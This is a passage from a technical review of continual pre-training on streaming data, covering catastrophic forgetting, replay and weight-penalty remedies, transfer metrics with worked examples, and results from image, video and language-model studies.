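# Continual Pre-training of Language and Vision-Language Models on Streaming Data

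## Background: updating a pre-trained model as new data arrives

Large language models and image models get most of their general ability from pre-training, a long first round of training on a huge body of text or images before they are adapted to particular tasks. The data for that round stops at some date. Continual pre-training continues from an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) using data that arrives later, in one round or many. The hope is to update the model without repeating all of pre-training.

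Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how much language models' performance declines without updates by testing them on forecasting questions generated automatically from each day's news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true/false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models recent news articles at test time could raise their scores, but performance still declined over time.

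Image models also become outdated, though less evenly. OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, learned from data up to 2020. *TIC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) found that it was about 8% less accurate than more recently trained models of the same type at matching images and captions from 2021–2022, and the gap was larger for captions that mention COVID-19. The average drop was only about 1% for recognising the everyday categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where objects such as teapots look much the same from year to year.

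### What the two simple responses cost

One response is joint training, which means pooling all the old and new data and training again from scratch. This works well but is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 500 million dollars in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. That figure covers several models and includes later training stages as well as pre-training, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of retraining one model.

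The bill also grows with every refresh, because the pool does. Suppose that training on one chunk of the stream costs $C$. Joint training after chunk $t$ then costs $tC$, and doing it after each of $T$ chunks costs

$$C(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C.$$

Training only on each new chunk takes $TC$ compute in total. With seven yearly chunks, this is $7C$, while retraining from scratch on all the data so far each year takes $28C$, four times as much. With twenty chunks, retraining takes more than ten times as much. A developer can also retrain less often. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) uses as its reference a series of language models retrained roughly every two years, although its data arrives monthly.

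An alternative that takes less compute is sequential training, which starts from the last checkpoint and trains only on the new chunk. It risks catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on a mix of old and new data settles on weights that suit both, while training on new data alone changes weights that mattered for the old task to suit the new one. They showed this with handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels by a different fixed rule for each task, and found that plain sequential training lost the earlier tasks. This is a harsher test than updating a model on web data, because two scrambling rules have almost nothing in common at the level of pixels, whereas next month's web looks a lot like this month's.

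### What the models learn to predict

Forgetting depends partly on the training objective. Most current language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by assigning a probability to each possible token, given the text so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

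Masked prediction instead hides some words in a passage, or patches in an image, and trains the model to predict them from what surrounds them. Both objectives are self-supervised because the targets come from the data itself. Supervised classification needs labels from people, and trains the model to assign high probability to the correct label from a fixed list. A fixed list is inconvenient for streaming data because the model has no output for a new category until someone adds one.

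CLIP has no such list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector; another, the text encoder, does the same for each caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to a true pair. The loss is

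$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model picks out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch. The second measures how well it picks out each caption's image from all the images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07.

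A batch of three shows how it works. The similarities here are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | "a lighthouse" | "a red ferry" | "a harbour at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse photo | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ferry photo | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Harbour photo | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Dividing by 0.1 turns the first row into 5, 3 and 1. The probability of the right caption for the lighthouse photo is $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^1) = 0.87$, and its loss is $-\log 0.87 = 0.14$. The ferry photo has a probability of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17. The harbour photo is more similar to the ferry caption than to its own, so its probability is only 0.26 and its loss is 1.35. The three losses average 0.55. The same calculation on the columns gives losses of 0.07, 0.86 and 0.24, which average 0.39. The loss for the batch is the mean of these two averages, 0.47. Uniform guessing among three options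 would give $\log 3$, or 1.10.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the harbour photo and the ferry caption. The next update will push those two apart, and it can do so only because they happen to share a batch. This matters for streams. If every pair in a batch comes from the newest chunk, no term in the loss keeps new images away from old captions, or the reverse. (CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, but size does not help if all of them are new.)

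### Kinds of stream

"New data" can mean quite different things, and a result for one kind of stream may not carry over to another.

Shuffling one dataset and cutting it into chunks produces a stream with minimal distribution shift. Garg and colleagues did this with ImageNet, using up to eight chunks. The chunks all follow the same distribution, so any drop in performance compared with training on all the data at once must come from training on the chunks in sequence.

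In a class-incremental stream, each chunk brings new categories. For example, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, divided the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 image collection into 20 tasks of five. Besides remembering old classes, the model has to tell apart classes that it never saw together (*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). In a domain-incremental stream, the labels stay the same and the inputs change (*PromptFusion*, 2023), as when photographs of animals give way to sketches of the same animals. For language models, which mostly train without labels, a change of domain usually means a change in the kind of text or in its language.

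Other streams are ordered by time. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, built one from photographs spanning 2004 to 2014 because they thought researchers could learn little about the real world from the artificial splits. Time-ordered data changes gradually and repeats itself. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, note that only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, though the pages may have changed since. A model that trains only on the latest crawl therefore still sees much old material, so "no old data" is a looser condition here than in the class-incremental experiments.

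### Three families of remedy

Replay mixes stored or generated examples from earlier in the stream into training on the new chunk. Penalties on weight change help keep the weights that mattered most for earlier data close to their old values. Distillation trains the updated model to reproduce the outputs of an older one. When the older model is the last checkpoint, the method is called Learning without Forgetting, which also has versions for CLIP.

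The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. After learning task A, with final weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the model trains on task B with the loss

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(w_k - a_k)^2.$$

They compare each penalty to a spring that ties a weight to its old value. The stiffness $F_k$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum measures how steeply the loss on A rises as weight $k$ moves, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts overall. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two weights each move by 0.5, one with $F = 8$ and the other with $F = 0.08$. The penalty is 1.0 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Training on B can therefore change the second weight with little penalty but has to keep the first close to its old value.

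EWC relies on the springs having unequal stiffness. In the scrambled-digit experiment, equally stiff springs on every weight protected task A much better than plain training did, but left too little freedom to learn task B properly. EWC protected task A and still left enough freedom to learn task B.

Replay requires storage for the old data, which a developer may have to delete under data-expiry rules. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for long sequences of tasks because the stored data would have to grow with the number of tasks. It has still become common in continual pre-training, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). EWC and distillation don't need the old data during the update, but Li and colleagues point out that the extra loss terms and model copies take more memory and time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object to distillation because, if training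 holds the model's answers on old tasks fixed, new learning can't improve them.

### Measuring what an update did

With a time-ordered stream, researchers can save the model after every chunk and test each version on every period. The results form a matrix. Here is an invented one, with accuracy in percent:

| Model trained up to | Test from 2021 | Test from 2022 | Test from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
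| 2021 | 60 | 52 | 44 |
| 2022 | 57 | 63 | 54 |
| 2023 | 50 | 58 | 66 |

In-period performance is the average of the diagonal: $(60+63+66)/3 = 63$. Backward transfer, as Garg and colleagues define it, is the average of the cells below the diagonal, where each model is tested on periods earlier than its own: $(57+50+58)/3 = 55$. Forward transfer is the average of the cells above the diagonal, where each model is tested on later periods: $(52+44+54)/3 = 50$.

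Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had earlier used the same two names for different quantities. Their backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier period's test between when the model first learned that period and the end of training, which here is $[(50-60)+(58-63)]/2 = -7.5$. Their forward transfer compares accuracy on the next period with that of an untrained network. If the untrained network scores 10% throughout, the result is $[(52-10)+(54-10)]/2 = 43$. The same matrix therefore yields a backward transfer of 55 or −7.5, depending on the formula, and only the second number directly shows that the model lost accuracy on earlier periods.

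The plain averages are also hard to interpret because some years make easier tests than others. In one of Garg and colleagues' runs, with all old data replayed, backward transfer was 33.8 and in-period performance was 26.4, which would suggest that the models handled old years better than the year they had just been trained on. Garg and colleagues therefore also report a relative version that subtracts each model's in-period score from the rest of its row. In the invented matrix, this gives a backward transfer of −10. However, this version still compares scores on different tests. Li and colleagues correct for difficulty more directly by subtracting, for each test month, the score of one reference model trained jointly on data from the whole period.

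An average score also doesn't show which answers changed. A model that gains twelve correct answers and loses ten has the same net gain as one that gains two and loses none, so Öncel and colleagues count gains and losses question by question.

### Three ways to test the same model

The score in each cell depends on the evaluation method. In a zero-shot test, the model gets no training on the task. CLIP, for instance, classifies an image by comparing its vector with the text vectors of the class names. A linear probe freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its outputs. Full fine-tuning trains all the model's weights on the task.

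Zero-shot accuracy and linear-probe accuracy can disagree badly. If an update rotated all of CLIP's image vectors by a fixed angle and left the text vectors unchanged, zero-shot accuracy could collapse, because images would no longer line up with the right class names. Linear-probe accuracy would stay the same, because the rotation preserves the visual information and a new classifier can adjust to it. Even without an update, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot scores were mostly 10 to 25 points below linear-probe scores, though the two rose and fell together across datasets (a correlation of 0.82).

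Fine-tuning is an even more forgiving test. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for that reason, arguing that fine-tuning adapts the model's representations to each dataset and so can hide what pre-training failed to learn. It can also hide what an update destroyed, if the task's own data is enough to rebuild it. However, a low score without any tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "spurious forgetting" in language models, where a model can no longer apply what it learned to the task, but a little training restores its performance.

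An evaluation of any update should check whether the model keeps what it knew and whether it serves downstream tasks better than before. Comparing the updated model with the old checkpoint on old material, preferably without fine-tuning, measures how much it has kept. On downstream tasks, the old checkpoint is only the minimum to beat, and joint training is a more demanding standard. A model that is never updated keeps all its knowledge but doesn't improve on downstream tasks, while an updated model might lose some facts about 2021 and still be the better starting point for nearly all current uses.

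## Self-supervised and supervised pre-training on streams of images

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, compared sequential and joint training of image encoders, with and without labels. They pre-trained more than 500 models and judged them mainly by their performance on downstream tasks.

The supervised models learned to classify labelled images. The self-supervised models used MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that needs no labels or captions. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, such as by cropping or recolouring, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar vectors and to separate them from negatives, which are the vectors of other images. A queue holds the 65,536 most recent negatives. With 256 images per batch, the queue is fully replaced every 256 steps, so after that many steps on a new chunk,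 every negative comes from it.

The models trained on four kinds of stream. The first three divide ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into four chunks of about 320,000.

- In the instance-incremental stream, every chunk contains all 1,000 classes, so the data hardly changes.
- In the random class stream, each chunk has 250 classes picked at random.
- In the distant class stream, Hu and colleagues used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to keep related classes together and make the chunks as unlike each other as possible.
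- In the domain-incremental stream, the chunks are clip art, paintings, photographs, sketches and quick line drawings from a collection called DomainNet, with about 48,000 images each.

After each chunk, they compared the sequential model with one trained jointly on everything up to that point. They tested both with linear probes on 12 datasets, including pets, cars, food and textures. The table shows how far the sequential model trailed the joint one on average, in percentage points.

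| Stream | Pre-training | 2 chunks | 3 chunks | 4 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Supervised | 2.26 | 3.27 | 4.83 |
| Instance | Self-supervised | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Random class | Supervised | 6.51 | 10.25 | 11.59 |
| Random class | Self-supervised | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
| Distant class | Supervised | 9.49 | 11.92 | 12.88 |
| Distant class | Self-supervised | 2.34 | 3.81 | 4.62 |

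Supervised training lost almost five points even on the instance stream, where the data distribution doesn't change between chunks. On every stream, sequential supervised models gained little from later chunks, while self-supervised ones generally kept improving. Self-supervised training fell clearly behind its joint version only on the distant class stream. Tests on object detection gave similar results.

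Each gap is between a model and its own jointly trained version, so a small gap doesn't mean high accuracy. When the classifiers had only a few examples per class, jointly trained supervised models clearly beat jointly trained self-supervised ones on most datasets. Textures were an exception, probably because ImageNet has no texture classes.

Hu and colleagues used only few-shot tests on DomainNet. Self-supervised sequential training matched joint training across four of the domains, but adding the line drawings opened a clear gap. The line drawings caused the largest drop in all five chunk orders they tried.

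They also tried a longer stream of eight chunks, drawn from 2.29 million images in 2,000 classes. The gaps grew with the number of chunks for both types of pre-training, but stayed much smaller without labels. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka et al., 2026), a survey of continual self-supervised learning, also reports that the gap to joint training widens as tasks accumulate, so a stream of four chunks is a mild test.

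To check the choice of method, Hu and colleagues repeated the distant class experiment with BYOL, which also matches altered copies of an image but uses no negatives. BYOL also trailed joint training visibly, but by much less than supervised training did. The advantage over supervised training therefore doesn't seem to depend on negatives.

### What replay and a weight penalty recovered

Hu and colleagues tried two remedies on the harder streams. For replay, they kept a random 10% of each finished chunk and mixed it into the next. The other remedy, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), is a penalty on weight change like EWC, but it estimates the importance of a weight from the encoder's outputs and so needs no labels. With $\theta_k^*$ the old value of weight $k$ and $f_\theta(x)$ the encoder's output for image $x$, the loss is

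$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{MoCo}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2, \qquad \Omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \|f_\theta(x_n)\|^2}{\partial \theta_k}\right|.$$

A weight is important if a small change to it would change the size of the output a lot. For example, suppose a made-up encoder has a single output, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights are 1. An old image with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0.1$ gives an output of 2.1. The derivative of the squared output is $2 \times 2.1 \times 2 = 8.4$ with respect to the first weight and $2 \times 2.1 \times 0.1 = 0.42$ with respect to the second, so the same change to the first weight incurs twenty times the penalty.

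On the distant class stream, MAS cut the gap after four chunks from 4.62 points to 3.17, and MAS with replay cut it to 2.10. Replay alone closed the gap on the five-domain stream and also helped on the eight-chunk stream.

A penalty strong enough to protect old knowledge can interfere with new learning. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes. With a strong EWC penalty, the network kept more ImageNet knowledge than with any other method they compared, but it reached only 42.1% on the scenes, against 56.9% with no penalty. Masip and colleagues also find that weight penalties in general sometimes retain more than other methods but reduce plasticity.

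Both remedies were cheap next to joint training. These are the training times Hu and colleagues recorded on the distant class stream, with totals that include 16.7 hours for the first chunk:

| Method | Chunk 2 (hours) | Chunk 3 (hours) | Chunk 4 (hours) | Total (hours) | Storage at chunk 4 (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 66 | 35 |
| With replay | 17.0 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 72 | 46 |
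| With MAS | 18.2 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 71 | 35 |
| With both | 22.4 | 24.4 | 26.4 | 90 | 46 |
| Joint | 31.1 | 46.5 | 66.6 | 161 | 140 |

By the fourth chunk, a sequential update was four times faster than joint training. Over the whole stream the ratio was 2.4, close to the 2.5 that the simple cost formula predicts for four chunks. But the last joint run took 66.6 hours, about as long as all four sequential rounds together. Sequential training therefore saves time for developers who want a current model after every chunk, but not for those who need only one model at the end and can store all the data until then.

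### Wider minima as an explanation

To explain why a model forgets less without labels, Hu and colleagues first confirmed that its features move less. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two networks represent a set of images identically, apart from rotation and scale. After the second distant class chunk, the similarity between the sequential and joint supervised models was only 0.4. For the self-supervised pair it was 0.7, or about 0.9 with both remedies.

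Their proposed reason is that self-supervised models settle in wider minima of the loss. Training on a new chunk moves the weights, and the wider the minimum, the less this raises the loss on old data.

To measure width, Hu and colleagues shifted the weights at random within a small range 50 times and recorded the worst accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on images from the first chunk. The self-supervised models did better on this test than supervised models trained on the same stream. They also moved along a straight line from the weights after chunk one to the weights after chunk two, and the loss changed more slowly for the self-supervised models. This second result gives weaker support than it appears to, because the line ends at the updated model, so a small change in loss along it is partly another measure of how little damage the update did.

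*Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021) also reported less forgetting together with a flatter loss, using smaller image collections. Hu and colleagues propose a causal link between the two only as a hypothesis, and this caution is justified because self-supervised and supervised models differ in more than flatness. Masip and colleagues describe a rival explanation, in which supervised training pulls all images of a class towards a single point and discards detail that other tasks could have used. Self-supervised training has to keep more of that detail, which alone could make its features more durable.

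Labels may not be the decisive difference either. Davari and colleagues also tested SupCon, a contrastive loss that uses labels to pull together images of the same class. They trained one network in turn on ImageNet, indoor scenes, birds and flowers. With SupCon and no protection against forgetting, it kept more linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet than an ordinary supervised network protected by Learning without Forgetting. The form of the loss therefore seems to matter even when labels are present. (SupCon might of course reach wide minima too.)

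An experiment could separate these accounts by changing flatness and holding everything else fixed. Optimizers that seek flat regions come close to this. One is C-Flat, which *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* (2026) describes as a way to reduce forgetting when training with labels. If it helps, flatness is probably useful, but that wouldn't establish that flatness explains the difference between supervised and self-supervised models. Testing that would require making a supervised model as flat as a self-supervised one and seeing whether the gap closes.

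### When more data hurts a task

A new chunk can lower a downstream score through forgetting or through negative transfer, in which pre-training on irrelevant data makes a model worse at a particular task. Hu and colleagues found a clear case of negative transfer with the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, which covers 37 breeds of cat and dog. One of the four distant class chunks contained Siamese cats, French bulldogs and many similar classes, and the other three contained none. When that chunk came second, accuracy on Pets fell significantly as the third and fourth chunks arrived.

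The drop also occurred in jointly trained models, although they still had all the cat and dog pictures. Joint training is therefore not a strict upper limit for any single task, and on some datasets the sequential model beat it. Negative transfer was worse in supervised models than in self-supervised ones, and replay and MAS reduced it. An average over 12 datasets hides these cases, which could matter to someone who wants the encoder for one purpose.

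### Continuous video

All these streams are easier to learn from, in one respect, than a live sensor feed. Hu and colleagues stored each chunk, shuffled it and passed over it 200 times, so every batch held a varied mix of pictures. Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022) point out in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning* that a system learning from its own sensors can't store an endless stream, so it can't make repeated passes over all of it. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical.

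Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026), in *I Have a Stream*, trained encoders from scratch on a 12-hour video of a walk through London. They sampled 3.75 frames per second and kept a window of 2,048 frames, about nine minutes of video, which moved forward one frame at a time. Each update used a random quarter of the window. Each frame stayed in the window for 2,048 steps and so contributed to about 512 updates. The model went through the video only once, so frames never returned after leaving the window.

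They compared MoCo v3, DINO and MAE. MoCo v3 is a contrastive successor to MoCo-v2. DINO trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides three quarters of each image's patches and trains a network to predict them. The table shows results for a small encoder after full fine-tuning on each task. ImageNet is scored by accuracy. Cityscapes (street scenes) and ADE20K (varied scenes) require a label for every pixel and are scored out of 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

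| Pre-training | ImageNet | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| MoCo v3, video in order | 68.7 | 52.0 | 19.4 |
| DINO, video in order | 72.7 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| MAE, video in order | 77.1 | 61.3 | 23.9 |
| StreamMAE, video in order | 77.5 | 63.8 | 26.1 |
| MAE, same video shuffled | 77.0 | 63.5 | 25.9 |

On ImageNet, pre-training with MoCo v3 was worse than no pre-training. Its negatives are other frames in the batch, which here often show the same street a second later, so the loss pushes apart pictures that should have similar vectors. MAE reconstructs each frame separately, so it doesn't have this problem. Contrastive learning's success in the 2021 experiments evidently relied on varied batches.

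Replay should restore some variety, and Yang and Ren (2025) built Memory Storyboard, a method for streaming video, around a long-term store of old frames. When Martinović and colleagues reproduced it, it scored only 71.0 on ImageNet and 49.2 on Cityscapes. However, they used a different type of network and caution that the method may need more tuning there.

MAE still did worse on ordered video than on shuffled frames, and the gap was wider with a larger encoder, which scored 58.2 on Cityscapes with ordered video and 67.8 with shuffled frames. The ordered stream differs from shuffled training in that consecutive batches overlap almost completely and the frames within each batch look alike. To separate these two effects, Martinović and colleagues shuffled the video once and then ran the same sliding window over it. Consecutive batches still overlapped, but each now contained varied frames,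 and the score recovered to 68.8, so the near-duplicates within each batch had caused the lower score.

StreamMAE keeps MAE's objective but varies the inputs more and skips more of the encoder's layers at random during training. It randomly changes the colours of frames and crops them in two stages, first choosing a region of the frame and then taking MAE's usual random crop inside it. Half the time, it draws four candidate regions and picks the one where the pixels changed most since the previous frame, which favours regions with passers-by over blank walls.

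With the larger encoder, StreamMAE reached 69.0 on Cityscapes and 32.7 on ADE20K, against 67.8 and 32.9 for MAE on shuffled frames. It also roughly matched shuffled training on kitchen, dashcam and daily-life video. However, the shuffled models used ordinary MAE without StreamMAE's extra variation, so similar scores don't prove that training on frames in order no longer hurts performance.

Fine-tuning hid part of the damage from training on ordered images. In the table, ordered and shuffled MAE score about the same on ImageNet after fine-tuning. But when Martinović and colleagues froze the small encoder and trained only a light classifier on top, ordered MAE scored 33.4%, shuffled MAE 40.0% and StreamMAE 40.2%.

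Longer streams improved results. After training on 95 hours of video from 58 walking tours, the small StreamMAE encoder scored higher on both Cityscapes and ADE20K than an MAE trained on ImageNet for the same number of steps. The larger StreamMAE encoder still trailed its ImageNet counterpart on ADE20K, scoring 36.5 against 39.8.

Martinović and colleagues did not test directly how much the encoder retained from early footage, but two of their results give indirect evidence. The larger encoder scored 73.8 on Cityscapes after training on a 50-hour stream ending in Budapest, but 69.4 after training on the 12-hour London video followed by the same Budapest footage, so the footage in between had a lasting effect. Averaging the weights from four checkpoints in the 95-hour run raised the score from 74.0 to 75.5, which suggests that the earlier checkpoints held something useful that the final one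 had lost.

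## Forgetting in language and vision models measured after brief fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues trained only image encoders and compared them mainly with jointly trained ones. Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Continual pre-training mitigates forgetting in language and vision*, applied one protocol to both language and vision models and compared each updated model with the checkpoint it started from. They first released the work in 2022, and its models are small by current standards.

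The protocol has five steps:

1. Take a pre-trained model whose original training data is no longer available.
2. Fine-tune a copy on a forgetting-control task, which resembles the original data more than the stream, and record its accuracy.
3. Continue pre-training the model itself on the next chunk, without replay or any other protection.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the updated model on a task from the new domain and another on the control task.
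5. Compare the control accuracy with the figure from step 2, then go back to step 3 for the next chunk.

Only the pre-training carries over from chunk to chunk. The new-domain task checks that the model learned something from the stream.

The language stream had five chunks of physics abstracts, each covering two fields with 10,000 abstracts per field. The new-domain task was to sort other abstracts into the ten fields. The control tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and SentEval, a set of 20 tests of how well a model represents sentences. For vision, the stream was iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and the control task was recognising everyday objects in the CORe50 dataset.

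| Model | Type of network | Pre-training objective |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | Transformer | Predict masked words |
| BEiT | Transformer | Predict masked image patches |
| ViT | Transformer | Classify labelled images |
| ResNet101 | Convolutional | Classify labelled images |

Transformers are the attention-based networks behind most current language models. Convolutional networks scan an image with small local filters. BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained on general text, including Wikipedia, and the vision models were pre-trained on ImageNet.

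### Small gains and small losses in language

The table gives accuracy in percent after full fine-tuning, with the result after a single epoch (one pass over the task's training data) in brackets.

| Task | Model | Before the stream | After 1 chunk | After 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts (new domain) | RoBERTa | 80.35 (78.10) | 82.59 (79.88) | 83.24 (81.19) |
| Abstracts (new domain) | BERT | 80.97 (78.39) | 82.64 (80.91) | 83.08 (81.84) |
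| Tweets (control) | RoBERTa | 93.40 (92.40) | 93.40 (92.40) | 92.90 (92.20) |
| Tweets (control) | BERT | 93.05 (92.70) | 92.95 (92.25) | 92.45 (91.90) |
| QNLI (control) | RoBERTa | 92.73 (91.76) | 91.96 (90.68) | 92.07 (90.85) |
| QNLI (control) | BERT | 90.43 (90.43) | 90.28 (90.01) | 90.01 (89.29) |

After five chunks, the control scores had fallen by less than a point with full fine-tuning and by at most 1.1 points with one epoch of fine-tuning. The gains on abstracts were also small, at 2.9 points for RoBERTa and 2.1 for BERT, and came mostly from the first chunk.

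Even these gains depend on the baseline. In a separate experiment on the same classification task, Cossu and colleagues recorded 82.25 for the original RoBERTa and 82.57 for the original BERT, about two points more than in the table. Against those scores, five chunks of pre-training gained only 1.0 points for RoBERTa and 0.5 for BERT.

The task left little room for improvement. A randomly initialized network with RoBERTa's architecture reached 80.48% after fine-tuning, so 100,000 labelled abstracts were enough to teach most of the task without pre-training.

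Cossu and colleagues also trained one RoBERTa classifier on the labelled chunks in turn to check that the abstracts could cause forgetting at all. It ended with 19.95% accuracy across the ten fields, which means it could classify only the last two. Replaying 500 stored examples raised accuracy to 52.94%.

Updates took about a day on a single GPU. Cossu and colleagues shortened this by training only on the abstracts whose loss under the current model was closest to the median. When the model was trained on half the data, a linear probe on the abstracts scored 73.6%, compared with 75.7% when it was trained on all of it. Training on a tenth of the data took a tenth of the time and lowered accuracy by about 7%, while other ways of choosing the examples lowered it by up to 14%.

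### Larger losses without full fine-tuning

Like a linear probe, SentEval trains only a small classifier on the model's sentence vectors. After training on the five chunks, BERT did worse on all ten of its tests that cover ordinary tasks, such as judging reviews, and RoBERTa did worse on nine. The average losses were 2.7 points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa fell from 89.5% to 85.7% on one test of sentiment in film reviews, although its fine-tuned score for sentiment in tweets had dropped by only half a point.

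The other ten tests measure what information the vectors contain about a sentence's form. Both models got slightly better at identifying a sentence's length and grammatical depth, but worse at detecting swapped neighbouring words (by 5.0 points for RoBERTa and 3.0 for BERT) and replaced words (by 6.2 and 4.9). Cossu and colleagues acknowledge the decline but do not consider it catastrophic, and suggest that the models' vocabulary had become specialised for abstracts.

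Linear probes on the control tasks also showed more forgetting than fine-tuning did. BERT lost 4.4 points on QNLI with a linear probe and 0.4 with full fine-tuning. The finding of "almost zero forgetting" therefore applies to fine-tuned models, but the frozen representations had clearly become worse.

### Objective or architecture?

In vision, the differences between models were much larger. These are the CORe50 scores before the stream and after five chunks:

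| Model | Full fine-tuning | One epoch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (supervised) | 94.72 → 74.35 | 94.28 → 57.60 | 82.50 → 22.01 |
| ViT (supervised) | 90.56 → 77.42 | 90.56 → 75.72 | 91.90 → 48.25 |
| BEiT (self-supervised) | 90.15 → 86.46 | 82.51 → 77.06 | 52.75 → 52.51 |

With full fine-tuning, the supervised models lost 20 and 13 points, and BEiT lost 3.7. Cossu and colleagues conclude that the objective is the main cause of forgetting and that the type of network matters little. They also say that one epoch is enough to recover BEiT's original performance, but BEiT was still 5.5 points below its earlier one-epoch score. Its linear-probe score held steady but was only slightly higher than ViT's reduced score.

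The key comparison is between ViT and BEiT, both 12-layer transformers pre-trained on ImageNet but with different objectives. ResNet and ViT both forgot a lot, and they share an objective despite their different architectures. No self-supervised convolutional network was tested, so in vision the case that the objective affects forgetting depends on one pair of models.

Besides their use of labels, BEiT and ViT also differ in how consistent their training targets were. BEiT learns to predict codes that a separate image encoder assigns to the hidden patches, and Cossu and colleagues kept this encoder fixed throughout. ViT had to switch from ImageNet's labels to iNaturalist's. Some of BEiT's advantage may come from its more consistent targets.

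Depth also seems to matter, although Cossu and colleagues play down its effect. With 24 layers, ViT lost only 5.2 points and BEiT 0.3, so the gap between the two objectives shrank from about nine points to five. The researchers caution that the larger ViT was unstable during fine-tuning.

A more serious gap is the lack of a new-domain test for vision. BEiT's upper layers changed less than those of the supervised models, which could mean that BEiT retained old knowledge or that it learned little from iNaturalist. Hu and colleagues' self-supervised encoders generally improved with new chunks of data, which makes the first explanation plausible, but we can't tell from BEiT's own results which is correct.

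### Lost or only harder to reach?

The randomly initialised network reached 75.79% on abstracts after one epoch of fine-tuning, which shows how much fine-tuning alone can contribute to a score. Cossu and colleagues report no such baseline for the control tasks, so it is unclear how much those scores depended on earlier knowledge.

The experiments by Cossu and colleagues show that, when labelled data was plentiful, the updated language models were still nearly as good a starting point for these tasks as before. That is useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway. The experiments don't show that a model still knows a particular fact, or that it could do the old tasks immediately. Cossu and colleagues say their approach doesn't suit a single model that must be ready for many tasks without further training.

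Researchers can look for surviving knowledge by comparing how quickly a model relearns a task with how quickly it first learned it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports this comparison for robot-control models on simulated tasks. After learning a new task, Pi0, a large pre-trained model, regained its best performance on the previous task in 6–11% of the original training steps. A small model trained from scratch needed 136–187% of the original steps on three of the four task collections and 33% on the fourth.

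Pi0's fast relearning suggests that it had retained some of what it learned before. However, it had been trained on a related task in the meantime, which might have made it faster at learning any task of that kind. Measuring how quickly it learns a completely new task at the same point would help rule this out.

A stronger test is to retrain the model on examples that don't reveal the answers it will be tested on. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions and answers about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

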